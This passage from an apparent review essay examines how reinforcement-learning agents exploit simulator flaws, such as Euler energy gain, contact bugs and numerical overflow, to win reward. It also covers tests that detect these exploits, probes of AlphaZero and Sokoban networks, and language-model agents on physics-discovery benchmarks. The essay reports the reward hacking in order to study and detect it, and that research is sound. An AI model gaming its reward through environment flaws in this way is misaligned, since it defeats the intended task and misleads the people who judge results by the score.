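A computer can't follow motion continuously. It calculates the forces at one instant, assumes that they hold for a short time h, and repeats. The simplest way to do this is the explicit Euler method, which calculates both the new position and the new velocity from the old ones. For a weight on a frictionless spring, it gives

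new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

where x is the displacement, v the velocity and ω the frequency in radians per unit of time. The energy per unit of mass is E = (v² + ω²x²)/2. When the new values go into this formula, the terms containing x·v cancel, which leaves

new E = (1 + ω²h²)·E

A real frictionless weight would keep its energy, but the simulated one gains some at every step. *High precision applications of lattice gauge theories* (2017) derives the same result for ω = 1 and notes that the error grows without bound.

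With ω = 1 and a time step of h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.70 times its starting value after 100 steps. Over the same simulated time, it reaches 1.65 times its starting value with h = 0.05 and 1.11 times with h = 0.01. An agent rewarded for the height of a swinging weight could earn reward from this false energy without doing anything.

A real pumping technique, by contrast, is to apply a constant push of 0.05 that always points in the direction of motion. If the weight starts at rest at a distance of 1, its next three half-swings reach 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. After about the same time as before, its energy is 1.3², or 1.69, times its starting value. An accurate simulator gives this figure at any sufficiently small time step, whereas the false gain disappears as the step shrinks.

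The false gain also rises with the square of the frequency. At ω = 5 and h = 0.1, the energy grows by 25% per step, so an agent can gain energy by making small, fast movements. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from the 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used a simple Euler method. Some of the creatures swam unrealistically fast by twitching small body parts rapidly.

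Most of the error disappears if the simulator calculates the new velocity first and uses it to find the new position. In the example with h = 0.1, the energy then varies by about 5% either way but doesn't keep growing. The mountain car's simulator uses this method, called symplectic Euler. *Splitting and composition methods in the numerical integration of differential equations* (2008) plots explicit and symplectic Euler for an oscillator with a step of 0.1, and only the explicit solution spirals outwards. The implicit Euler method, which *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems* (2026) applies to the same kind of oscillator, loses energy instead, so a simulator that uses it could make a real technique look worthless. It divides the energy by 1 + ω²h² at each step, leaving only 37% after 100 steps of 0.1.

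### Contacts, grids and motors

Solid bodies can't overlap in reality, but in a simulator they may overlap at the end of a time step, and the program then has to push them apart, which can add energy. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the correction threw them upwards. The robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, identifies contacts that stick when they should slide as another error that a policy can exploit. It also warns that soft contact models can let a part slide into a tight hole where a real part would jam.

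Flow simulators can't represent eddies smaller than their cells. *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body under High Reynolds Number Turbulent Flow* (2024) reports that, at the same time step, a cylinder's drag coefficient was 0.525 with 28,874 cells, 0.788 with 85,849 and 0.791 with 182,612. Although the last two figures suggest that the result had settled, cutting the time step to a quarter with 182,612 cells raised the coefficient by 13%, to 0.893. That change is larger than the 8% drag reduction from Rabault and colleagues' jets, though theirs was at a far lower Reynolds number. A coarse grid can also miss a phenomenon entirely. *High-lift Wing Separation Control via Bayesian Optimization and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Montalà, Font and colleagues, 2026) simulates a three-part wing, and its 10-million-point training grid misses a peak from vortex shedding that appears with 81 million points.

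According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), most simulators let actions take effect immediately, but real mechanical parts add delays. An agent trained in such a simulator can learn movements that no real motor could make.

### The racing car that slalomed

Small self-driving race cars trained in simulation often slalom on a real track, swinging the steering from one limit to the other. Earlier researchers had attributed this to time-optimal control, where the fastest solution often switches between extremes. The mountain car's rule of pushing at full strength in the direction of travel is a legitimate example of such switching.

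In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) argue instead that slaloming exploits the simulator's discrete time steps. The simulated steering can jump from full left to full right between steps. On a real car, the steering motor needs time to turn the wheels, the car's weight shifts and the tyres scrub against the road.

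Their agent drives from 170 distance readings and controls the throttle and steering. For a throttle setting T between 0 and 1, the reward at each step is

5T² − 2 (if the steering has just gone from one full lock to the other)

or simply 5T² otherwise. A crash ends the trial without a further penalty, so its cost is the reward the agent would have earned by driving on. Trained with PPO, the agent stopped making the penalised reversals within its first 50,000 steps, out of 20 million. With soft actor-critic, it needed almost 6 million.

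The penalty applies only when the steering goes from full lock on one side to full lock on the other, so a swing from 99% to 99% is not penalized. Sivashangaran and colleagues chose this narrow rule so that the agent could still corner sharply, and the real car showed no sign of exploiting it with swings just short of full lock.

They also argue that the penalty leaves performance in simulation unchanged and only improves driving on hardware, so slaloming can't be part of the fastest way to drive. However, every reward compared in their published lap times included the penalty, so those times don't test the claim. If the claim is right, slaloming was a habit that gave the agent no advantage but that the simulator failed to discourage, unlike the swimmers' twitching, which gave them extra speed.

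### Unrewarded measures and energy accounts

The weakest useful test is to measure something that the reward left out. Sivashangaran and colleagues did not reward lap time, but their PPO agent averaged 52.3 seconds on the training track, compared with 59.6 for soft actor-critic. Its path also differed from a computed minimum-curvature racing line by an average of only 0.08% of the track's width, or about 2 mm. The reward doesn't explain such close agreement, because the agent was at full throttle everywhere and would have earned as much on any other line that allowed full throttle. On two unfamiliar tracks, its path differed from the computed line by about 14% and 16% of the width.

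Checking a measure that the agent isn't rewarded for works well for detecting specification gaming, such as a boat that scores points without finishing the race. It works less well for detecting simulator errors, because the same error can improve both the reward and the unrewarded measure. For example, if an error lets a creature rewarded for speed swim impossibly fast by twitching, the creature will also finish a race sooner.

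Checking whether energy and momentum balance is a direct test for simulator errors. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that Robert Feldt evolved to stop aircraft on a carrier with a braking cable. It almost immediately found nearly perfect solutions that put hardly any force on the aircraft. Removing all of an aircraft's momentum takes force, so the simulator had to be wrong. The program had applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the computer recorded it as zero.

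Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, applied similar reasoning to tests of robot arms. In one trial, a policy put a can into a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot was not touching it. It gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift the 10-gram can about 24 metres. The effect was accidental and usually ruined a good placement, but an agent rewarded for throwing could have used it.

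The researchers' tool, SimuGuard, flags an object that starts moving at a contact much faster than gravity or the robot can explain. Part of the check compares its speed with

√(2g·Δz)

the speed it would reach by falling freely through the same drop, Δz. Engineers who reviewed the videos agreed with 37 of 40 flagged events in the basket task. On two other sets of tasks, however, fewer than a third of the checked flags were real errors, so a person still has to look.

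The result can also depend on which conserved quantity is checked. Box surfing might pass an energy check, because the simulated agents' motors are allowed to do work, but it would fail a momentum check, because nothing received the opposite push. Neither check would detect steering that turns instantly or friction that is too high.

### Changing the simulator

A finer simulator tests whether a gain depends on the step or grid size. Montalà, Font and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Flow Separation Control Strategies in 3D Wings via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to control jets on a steeply tilted wing. Without control, the air separated from the wing's upper surface. The agent learned to suck air in near the front edge and blow it out further back, which kept the flow attached. Suction is a known remedy for separation that Ludwig Prandtl demonstrated in 1904. The coarse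 training grid had 16 million degrees of freedom, and the researchers then ran the finished policy on a grid with 418 million:

| | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lift divided by drag, no control | 3.64 | 3.65 |
| Lift divided by drag, with control | 18.37 | 18.52 |
| Lift fluctuations, no control | 0.0226 | 0.0334 |
| Lift fluctuations, with control | 0.0296 | 0.0205 |

The gain in efficiency is almost the same on the coarse and fine grids, but the agent's control made lift less steady on the coarse grid and steadier on the fine one. A result can therefore pass this test for one quantity and fail it for another. Both grids use the same equations and idealised jets, so any error in those would affect both.

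Comparing results from different grids can show that a simulator isn't ready for an agent. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), results from two grids differed by 11.5% for a flow at a Reynolds number of 100 with no controller running, so the researchers compared controllers at a Reynolds number of 30 instead.

A different simulator can reveal errors that a finer version of the same one would repeat. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in its basket, with no robot present. In PhysX, the physics engine behind the original test, the can flew out from 91% of them. In MuJoCo, another engine, it flew out from 5%, because MuJoCo separates overlapping bodies gradually. But shortening MuJoCo's correction time from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised the figure to 42%, so part of the difference came from the settings.

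Some simulators are neural networks trained on recorded motion to predict a robot's next state. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that the accuracy of these predictions is an unreliable guide to whether policies trained in the simulator will work outside it. Singh trained walking policies inside learned simulators and tested them in a conventional physics model. Failed policies fell in at most 0.2% of the episodes generated by the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. Eighteen retrained copies of one simulator all predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced failing policies.

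A simulator can be accurate on average and still respond wrongly to the agent's actions. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* describes a fast substitute for a flow simulator. The substitute's predicted scores had a correlation of 0.9996 with the true scores, but its gradients, which the agent uses to change its actions, had a correlation of only 0.459 with those of the full simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a critic during training to find behaviour that exposes the simulator's largest mistakes, which further training then corrects.

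### Bounds and removals

An analytic bound such as the Carnot limit comes from theory, so a simulated cycle that exceeds it reveals an error, however the simulator is coded. Staying below the limit is weaker evidence, because an engine with a true efficiency of 0.30 could gain 0.05 from a flaw and still fall short of a limit of 0.40. Beeler and colleagues' result is more convincing because it matches the limit almost exactly. The racing line is a less useful comparison because it is the path of least curvature, which isn't always the fastest. Coming close to it therefore doesn't establish a limit on lap time.

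A real technique should stop working when researchers remove its physical cause and keep working when they remove the suspected flaw. To remove the cause for an albatross agent, researchers could make the wind uniform, and the agent should then gain nothing from its climbs and dives.

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the flaw that threw the can by replaying failed trials with exactly the same actions and changing one setting just before the throw. Limiting how fast PhysX pushes bodies apart turned 18 of 21 failures into successes. But making the can ten times heavier, which didn't address the cause, did the same for 14. The number of successes was therefore poor evidence by itself. The can's median peak speed was more informative, at 1.4 m/s with the limit and 3.7 m/s with the heavier can.

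They eventually traced the fault to a threshold in PhysX's collision detection. The program treated some very small triangles in the basket's thin wall as having no area, so it reported overlaps of about 2 cm where the can and the wall did not touch. With a smaller threshold, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on five container tasks, compared with 89 before, and no object was thrown. When the speed limit, a cruder fix, stayed on throughout, success on one of the tasks fell from 90% to 50%, so removing a flaw can also spoil sound behaviour.

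### Trials on hardware

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged robot with a matching simulator. In early experiments, policies scored highly in the simulator by jittering the robot's feet, but the real robot could not move forward that way. The researchers then shook the simulated motors at high frequency and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until the body no longer slid along the ground. Some toys do move by vibrating, so the researchers needed the real robot to show that this motion came from a flaw in the simulator.

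After these corrections, they trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tried ten of them on the robot without further training. All ten walked in the right direction, but the simulator didn't identify the best one, since the policy that did best in simulation came sixth on the robot.

Sivashangaran and colleagues' policy also worked on hardware. On three small tracks, a one-tenth-scale car averaged between 9.1 and 9.6 seconds per lap, about 12% faster than a human demonstration. It took a right-angled corner at up to 5 m/s without slaloming, though it ran wide at that speed. They report no hardware run without the steering penalty, so the trial doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

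A good gait can fail on hardware because its timing is slightly off, so failure doesn't prove that the policy exploited the simulator. Lupu and colleagues' simulator, for example, leaves out a one-step delay that they found in the motors of a cheaper version of the robot. A researcher can add the missing delay and train again. If the agent finds essentially the same gait with adjusted timing, the technique was probably sound.

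A successful hardware test shows only that a technique works under the conditions of the trial, and those conditions can change. The Open Ant robot, for example, wore holes in its feet, and dust from the wooden floor changed their grip. A successful test also doesn't show that the agent pursued the intended goal. The jets that bent the cylinder's wake to one side would probably reduce drag and produce the same unwanted sideways force in a real channel.

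## Does an agent that uses a technique understand the physics behind it?

A technique can pass every test for simulator errors even if the agent contains no explanation of why it works. It is hard to settle whether the agent understands the physics, partly because "understand" can mean several things. The agent may have a policy that works in the conditions it trained on, a policy that keeps working when the physics changes, or an internal representation of the law behind the technique, and it can have one of these without the others.

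### Achievements that come apart

Doubling gravity in the mountain car's simulator makes the car swing about 1.4 times as fast. A memorised list of throttle settings would then be mistimed and would probably never get the car to the flag. The rule of pushing in the direction of travel would still work, with more swings, even though nothing in that rule represents gravity.

Most of the agents described so far have succeeded in fresh trials under their training conditions, which is enough to show that their policies work there. To show that a policy copes with different physics, researchers have to change the conditions and run it without further training. Tsang and colleagues' swimmer doesn't show this, because it learned its stroke for a surface with friction through more trial and error. Chen and colleagues' albatross agent comes closer, since it kept soaring in wind that varied from place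 to place, a condition it had never encountered in training.

Researchers have to look inside the network to show that an agent represents a physical law, because no score can establish this. They look for a quantity such as energy in the network's activations, the numbers that its units compute. They then alter those numbers and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the law predicts.

The Carnot engine shows why the difference between using a technique and understanding it matters. Anyone who knows the theory can work out that raising the hot reservoir from 500 K to 600 K raises the efficiency limit from 0.4 to 0.5, and that the engine must then compress the gas adiabatically by a factor of 2.83 instead of 2.15. A network that evolved with a 500 K reservoir would probably start the hot stroke too early at 600 K.

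### Mechanics from two or three cases

In *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng and Zhu (2026) tested how far a policy generalizes beyond its training cases. One of their problems is finding the brachistochrone, the curve along which a bead slides from one point to a lower one in the least time. The solution is part of a cycloid, the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel.

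The agent starts from a guess, such as a straight line, and moves points on the curve up or down in small steps. It observes the current curve and the coordinates of the end point. Its reward is

r = sign(previous travel time − new travel time)

so it gains a point for each change that makes the slide faster and loses one for each change that makes it slower. Peng and Zhu trained agents on one, two or three neighbouring end points, switching between them from one episode to the next. The full set was (1.95, 1.25), (2.00, 1.20) and (2.05, 1.15), where the second number is the drop. They then froze each network and gave it a single attempt at each of many other end points.

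A prediction passed if its R² was at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the curve's average height everywhere. Guessing a straight line to the middle end point scores about −0.3, well short of passing. Still, the threshold allows a typical error of about 0.1 in a total drop of 1.2.

Agents trained on one end point passed only close to it. Agents trained on two or three passed over a larger area than the corresponding single-case agents covered between them. The same happened with the lowest-energy state of a quantum oscillator and with a square elastic plate, clamped at its edges, that bends under a load. For the plate, the agents trained on three similar cases gave these results at more distant ones:

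| What varied | Training cases near | Distant test cases | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 5 × 10⁻⁵ MPa | 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 18 × 10⁻⁵ MPa | 0.94 and 0.91 |
| Side length | 140 mm | 100 and 220 mm | 0.94 and 0.92 |
| Orientation | 40° | 12° and 78° | 0.91 and 0.91 |

This is good evidence that a policy can work in conditions well outside a narrow training set. But "two or three observations" refers to the number of physical set-ups, and the agent practised on each one repeatedly. The designers also supplied much of the physics. The reward came from the exact travel time or energy, and the agent received the load, size or end point as an input. When the load varied, the designers made the size of the agent's adjustments depend on it, which built part of the adaptation into the actions. Even in the tests, the program calculated the travel time or energy at every step and kept the best solution from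 the attempt.

The laws never changed, and accuracy fell gradually with distance from the training cases. Peng and Zhu attribute the results to smoothness (similar problems have similar solutions) and limit their claims to ranges where this holds. The oscillator is a sharper test because its lowest-energy state depends only on the product of mass and frequency. An agent that had learned this law should give the same answer for a mass of 1 and a frequency of 4 as for a mass of 2 and a frequency of 2.

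### Reading concepts from a chess network

Some of the most detailed work inside trained networks concerns games, where the rules take the place of physical laws. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked in its network for concepts that human players use, such as material (the value of the pieces on the board) and king safety. Their tool was a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a concept from the activations in one layer:

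estimate = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, and the researchers fitted w and b to up to 100,000 positions from human games without changing AlphaZero's weights. If the probe works on a trained layer but not on the raw board or an untrained network, training has made the concept easier to extract.

Many concepts passed this test. The probes often stayed inaccurate for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then improved quickly. McGrath and colleagues also approximated AlphaZero's evaluation of a position with a weighted count of the pieces. By 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He described a similar order, in which AlphaZero learned about material first and king safety later.

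A probe shows only that the activations and the concept vary together. A network can encode a concept without using it to judge a position. For example, McGrath and colleagues could read a concept called imbalance from the early layers of AlphaZero's network but not from the last one, and the concept had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation. The match with human concepts can also be temporary. The probe for threats, as a conventional chess program defines them, became more accurate during training, then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger.

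### Changing an agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) both probed and altered an agent's activations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It learned from reward over 250 million steps, without a separate model of the game. Its network has a grid of cells that matches the 8 × 8 board and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

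Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, which side the agent would next enter it from and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, these plans became more accurate.

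To find out whether the plans mattered, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They then added the probes' own weights to the activations at a few squares:

new z = z + w

The researchers marked the short route as one the agent would never use, and the start of the long route as its next choice. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In levels where a box had two routes, the agent pushed it the long way 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. So the plans influence what the agent does.

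Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly decoded the connections in another Sokoban network trained without a model. Some encode how each move changes a position, which is part of the game's rules. Together, these studies are strong evidence that reward alone can produce an internal representation of how an environment works.

The network's design helped, because its grid matches the board and so gives every square its own place in the activations. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more standard type of network, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. They also show the agent planning in unfamiliar levels, such as when walls appear partway through, but these are selected examples, not success rates.

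### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

A network can also predict a physical system almost perfectly without having learned the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The network took no actions and received no reward, so the result applies to reinforcement learning agents only by analogy.

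Kepler could predict orbits too, by describing them as ellipses. Newton explained them with a force,

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it further, this time to output the force on a planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, which should have been plenty for a network that already used Newton's law. Its answers for the rest were poor.

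They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

which doesn't involve distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search returned Newton's law every time.

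The comparison puts the network at some disadvantage because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly. The recorded positions contain almost no information about that mass, since a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. This may explain why the formulas handle mass so badly, but not why three of the five omit distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and presented them to the network as unrelated symbols, so it never formed an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, added noise during training, and gave every sun the same gravitational strength. When the network was given 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly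 (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

The equations of motion suggest why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. To predict the next position from only two, a network also has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. By limiting the input to two positions, the designers left the network little alternative to computing the force. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured fitting ellipses.

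Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would work better in situations unlike its training data. This is plausible, since Newton's law would still apply if a second star were added to the system, but the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse.

### Competence as a kind of understanding

People often say that someone understands a sailing boat if they can handle it in any wind, even if they can't explain lift. By this standard, an agent that acts well in enough different conditions understands something about the world.

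Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gave this position a mathematical form. They considered an agent that can pursue many goals, each with up to n sub-goals, and that always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices alone reveal P with an error of at most

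√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a robot could choose between "at least seven successes in ten pushes" and "fewer than seven". A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely, so the threshold at which its choice flips indicates how often a push succeeds. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.24 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 101. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and less general agents.

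An agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about how its environment works. But the theorem doesn't cover most of the agents that rediscovered techniques, because they trained for a single goal, such as climbing in a thermal. Richens and colleagues also proved that you can't recover anything about P from an agent that is only good at goals it must reach in one step.

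The theorem shows that the policy contains the information. It doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

Adapting to changed physics also takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. An agent may learn that two quantities change together, and reach every goal in its usual environment, without learning which one drives the other. It needs that information to adapt if someone changes the environment.

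### Who supplies the explanation?

The opposing position is that only the scientists who interpret the policy understand the physics. Peng, Huang and colleagues worked out why the yxx pulse pattern helps, and Reddy and colleagues matched the glider's learned control law to Reichmann's rules. The agents produced only pulses and bank angles. Even with a probe, someone has to decide what to look for, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their search for the force.

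Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts without naming them beforehand. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a short list of weights, v, that satisfied

v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected)

at each step, where z again stands for the network's activations. They kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that human games captured as well as AlphaZero's did.

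Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, but there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

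If the gains are real, AlphaZero's network contained something useful that the best human players lacked, so the interpreters can't have supplied all the knowledge, though they did supply the reasons for the moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had chosen to move it right away. Schut and colleagues explain that the advanced pawn weakens the black king enough to justify a later queen sacrifice. AlphaZero produced only the moves, and the researchers warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

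An explanation is also useful in conditions that nobody has tried. Anyone who knows the energy formula for dynamic soaring can tell that the technique is useless in a uniform wind. Chen and colleagues' agent never trained in one, so it might well keep climbing and diving there until it runs out of energy.

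## Can language-model agents rediscover what they have already read about?

Unlike a network that evolved the Carnot cycle from random weights, a language model could have learned the cycle from a book. Language models learn by predicting text from enormous collections that include textbooks, journal articles and program code. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run programs or experiments, read the results and decide what to do next. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works. If it produces the Carnot cycle, the result alone doesn't show whether it worked the cycle out or repeated a textbook.

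The text that language models have read is prior data, one of the kinds of guidance described at the start, and for a known technique it usually contains the complete answer. Such models now also solve problems that nobody had solved before. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which agents and physicists together reconstructed, for the first time, the direction of every magnet in a grid of 2,178 tiny magnets from blurred magnetic images. The question here is therefore where a technique came from, not how capable the models are.

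### Recall as a rival explanation

The training history of an agent that starts from random weights shows how it learned. For the teleportation agents, the size of the search roughly explains how many trials they needed. A language model that has read about teleportation may write the correct gate sequence on its first attempt, so the number of attempts doesn't show how much it had to discover.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much one model's answers depended on recognising the case. The model, which has about 20 billion weights, read two rival accounts of some evidence and had to pick the one that was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's equations. In one condition the accounts kept their real names and terms. In another, arbitrary labels replaced them. Guessing would give 50%:

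| Episode | Real names | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model still chose correctly on relativity after the relabelling, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. In the other four episodes, it chose correctly in only 17 of 48 relabelled trials. Lost recall can't explain the whole drop, because relabelling also made the model do much worse on the invented episodes, which it can't have read about. Meaningful words must therefore help in some other way too, perhaps by making it easier to tell which account is bolder.

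### Worlds with different laws

A tester can change the laws of physics so that no book contains the answer. *NewtonBench* does this with 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. But Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) say in *DiscoverPhysics* that the altered laws keep the same general form as the textbook ones, so the agent already knows roughly what to look for.

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds that depart further from ordinary physics, and they keep 11 of them private. In each world, particles push or pull on one another along the line between them, with a force of size

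F(r, qᵢ, qⱼ, t)

where r is the distance between two particles, qᵢ and qⱼ are their charges (whatever determines how they respond to the force), and t is time. The simulator gives every particle one charge for producing the force and another for feeling it, so a particle can pull on others without being pulled itself. *EvoSCM* (2026), which later used the benchmark, lists hidden sources, hidden types of particle, preferred directions in space and forces that change with time among the features of the public worlds.

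The agent learns from its instructions that the laws may differ from our own, but not how. In each round it places test particles, chooses their velocities and charges, and receives their later positions with 5% noise. It can also use a program to fit the constants in a law it has proposed. Finally, it submits the law as code, with an explanation in words. To pass, the agent needs code that predicts new trajectories with a normalised error below 10% and an explanation that another language model, using a rubric written by people, scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

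Of the 11 models that Wiemann and colleagues tested in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 11 of the 22 at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed eight in five attempts, and none of the others passed more than two. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the program chose starting positions at random, which recall alone would not explain.

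GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions. They kept improving, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting its constants. Vafa and colleagues' network likewise predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the law behind them. The two language models' final explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, are too close to rank them.

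The worlds don't completely rule out recall. One uses a force that fades exponentially with distance, which Hideki Yukawa proposed for the atomic nucleus in 1935, so a model can recognise the formula and fit it. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are unusual but not genuinely novel. But the strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, including one with unseen particles that act like dark matter. Dark matter is widely written about, so familiarity with an idea did not ensure that the models would notice when it applied.

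Later studies have used these worlds to improve agents. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, have one model experiment while another writes down lessons for later attempts, without changing any weights. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, bring back reinforcement learning. They train a language model to choose the next investigation, and reward it by

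rₜ = (best score up to step t) − (best score up to step t − 1)

so that it earns something only when it improves on its own record. This training raised the final results in physics discovery and in three other kinds of research task. The agent learns by trial, error and a score, like the glider and the swimmers, but its starting point is a network that has already absorbed a library. Wiemann and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning could raise scores on their benchmark, and cautioned that the gains might not carry over to scientific discovery in general.

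### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell agents that the physical laws might be unusual, which would have been a large hint. They put an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes, using a system called LongChang, and invited it to explore without giving it a research task. Of the 15 scenes, one obeys ordinary physics and the others each have one altered law. In one scene, for example, a constant force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten units of time. The agent has up to 100 turns to move things, build instruments such as a pendulum, and write a report.

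Yang and colleagues count a discovery only if the report describes the law correctly and the agent's own experiments support every claim. GPT-6-Astra met this standard in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did.

The models responded differently to the red ball. While holding a blue ball for another experiment, GPT-6-Astra saw the red one start to move. It put off its planned test, timed the delay and found that pushing the blue ball also stopped the red one. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. In another scene, a red and a blue ball changed colour each time they collided, which could mean that they swapped colours or that each one flipped. GPT-6-Astra tested this by colliding two red balls, which would stay red if they swapped colours and turn blue if each one flipped. They stayed red, which indicated that the balls swapped colours.

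GPT-6-Astra's lead over the other models is less clear than it appears from the scores. Claude Opus 5 described the altered law correctly in 7 runs, and GPT-6-Astra did so in 8. Their scores differed because all of Claude's reports failed the check on evidence, while all but one of GPT-6-Astra's passed. The only judge was GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, and it gave the highest marks for evidence to the two OpenAI models tested. Their reports may have been better, but a second judge would make the result more convincing.

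In a further test, Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each scene. It made discoveries in 12 runs, up from 7, but with so few runs the increase could be due to chance. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help because the agent still stopped after about 40. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough evidence.

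No textbook describes a ball that stops for ten counts when someone pushes its neighbour, so GPT-6-Astra can't have recalled that law. But it could have recalled how to investigate a law, because scientific writing is full of controlled experiments like the collision of two red balls. Altered worlds therefore test whether a model can find a new fact with known methods, but not whether it could have found a known technique, such as the Carnot cycle, without having read about it.

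### Hiding the identity of the system

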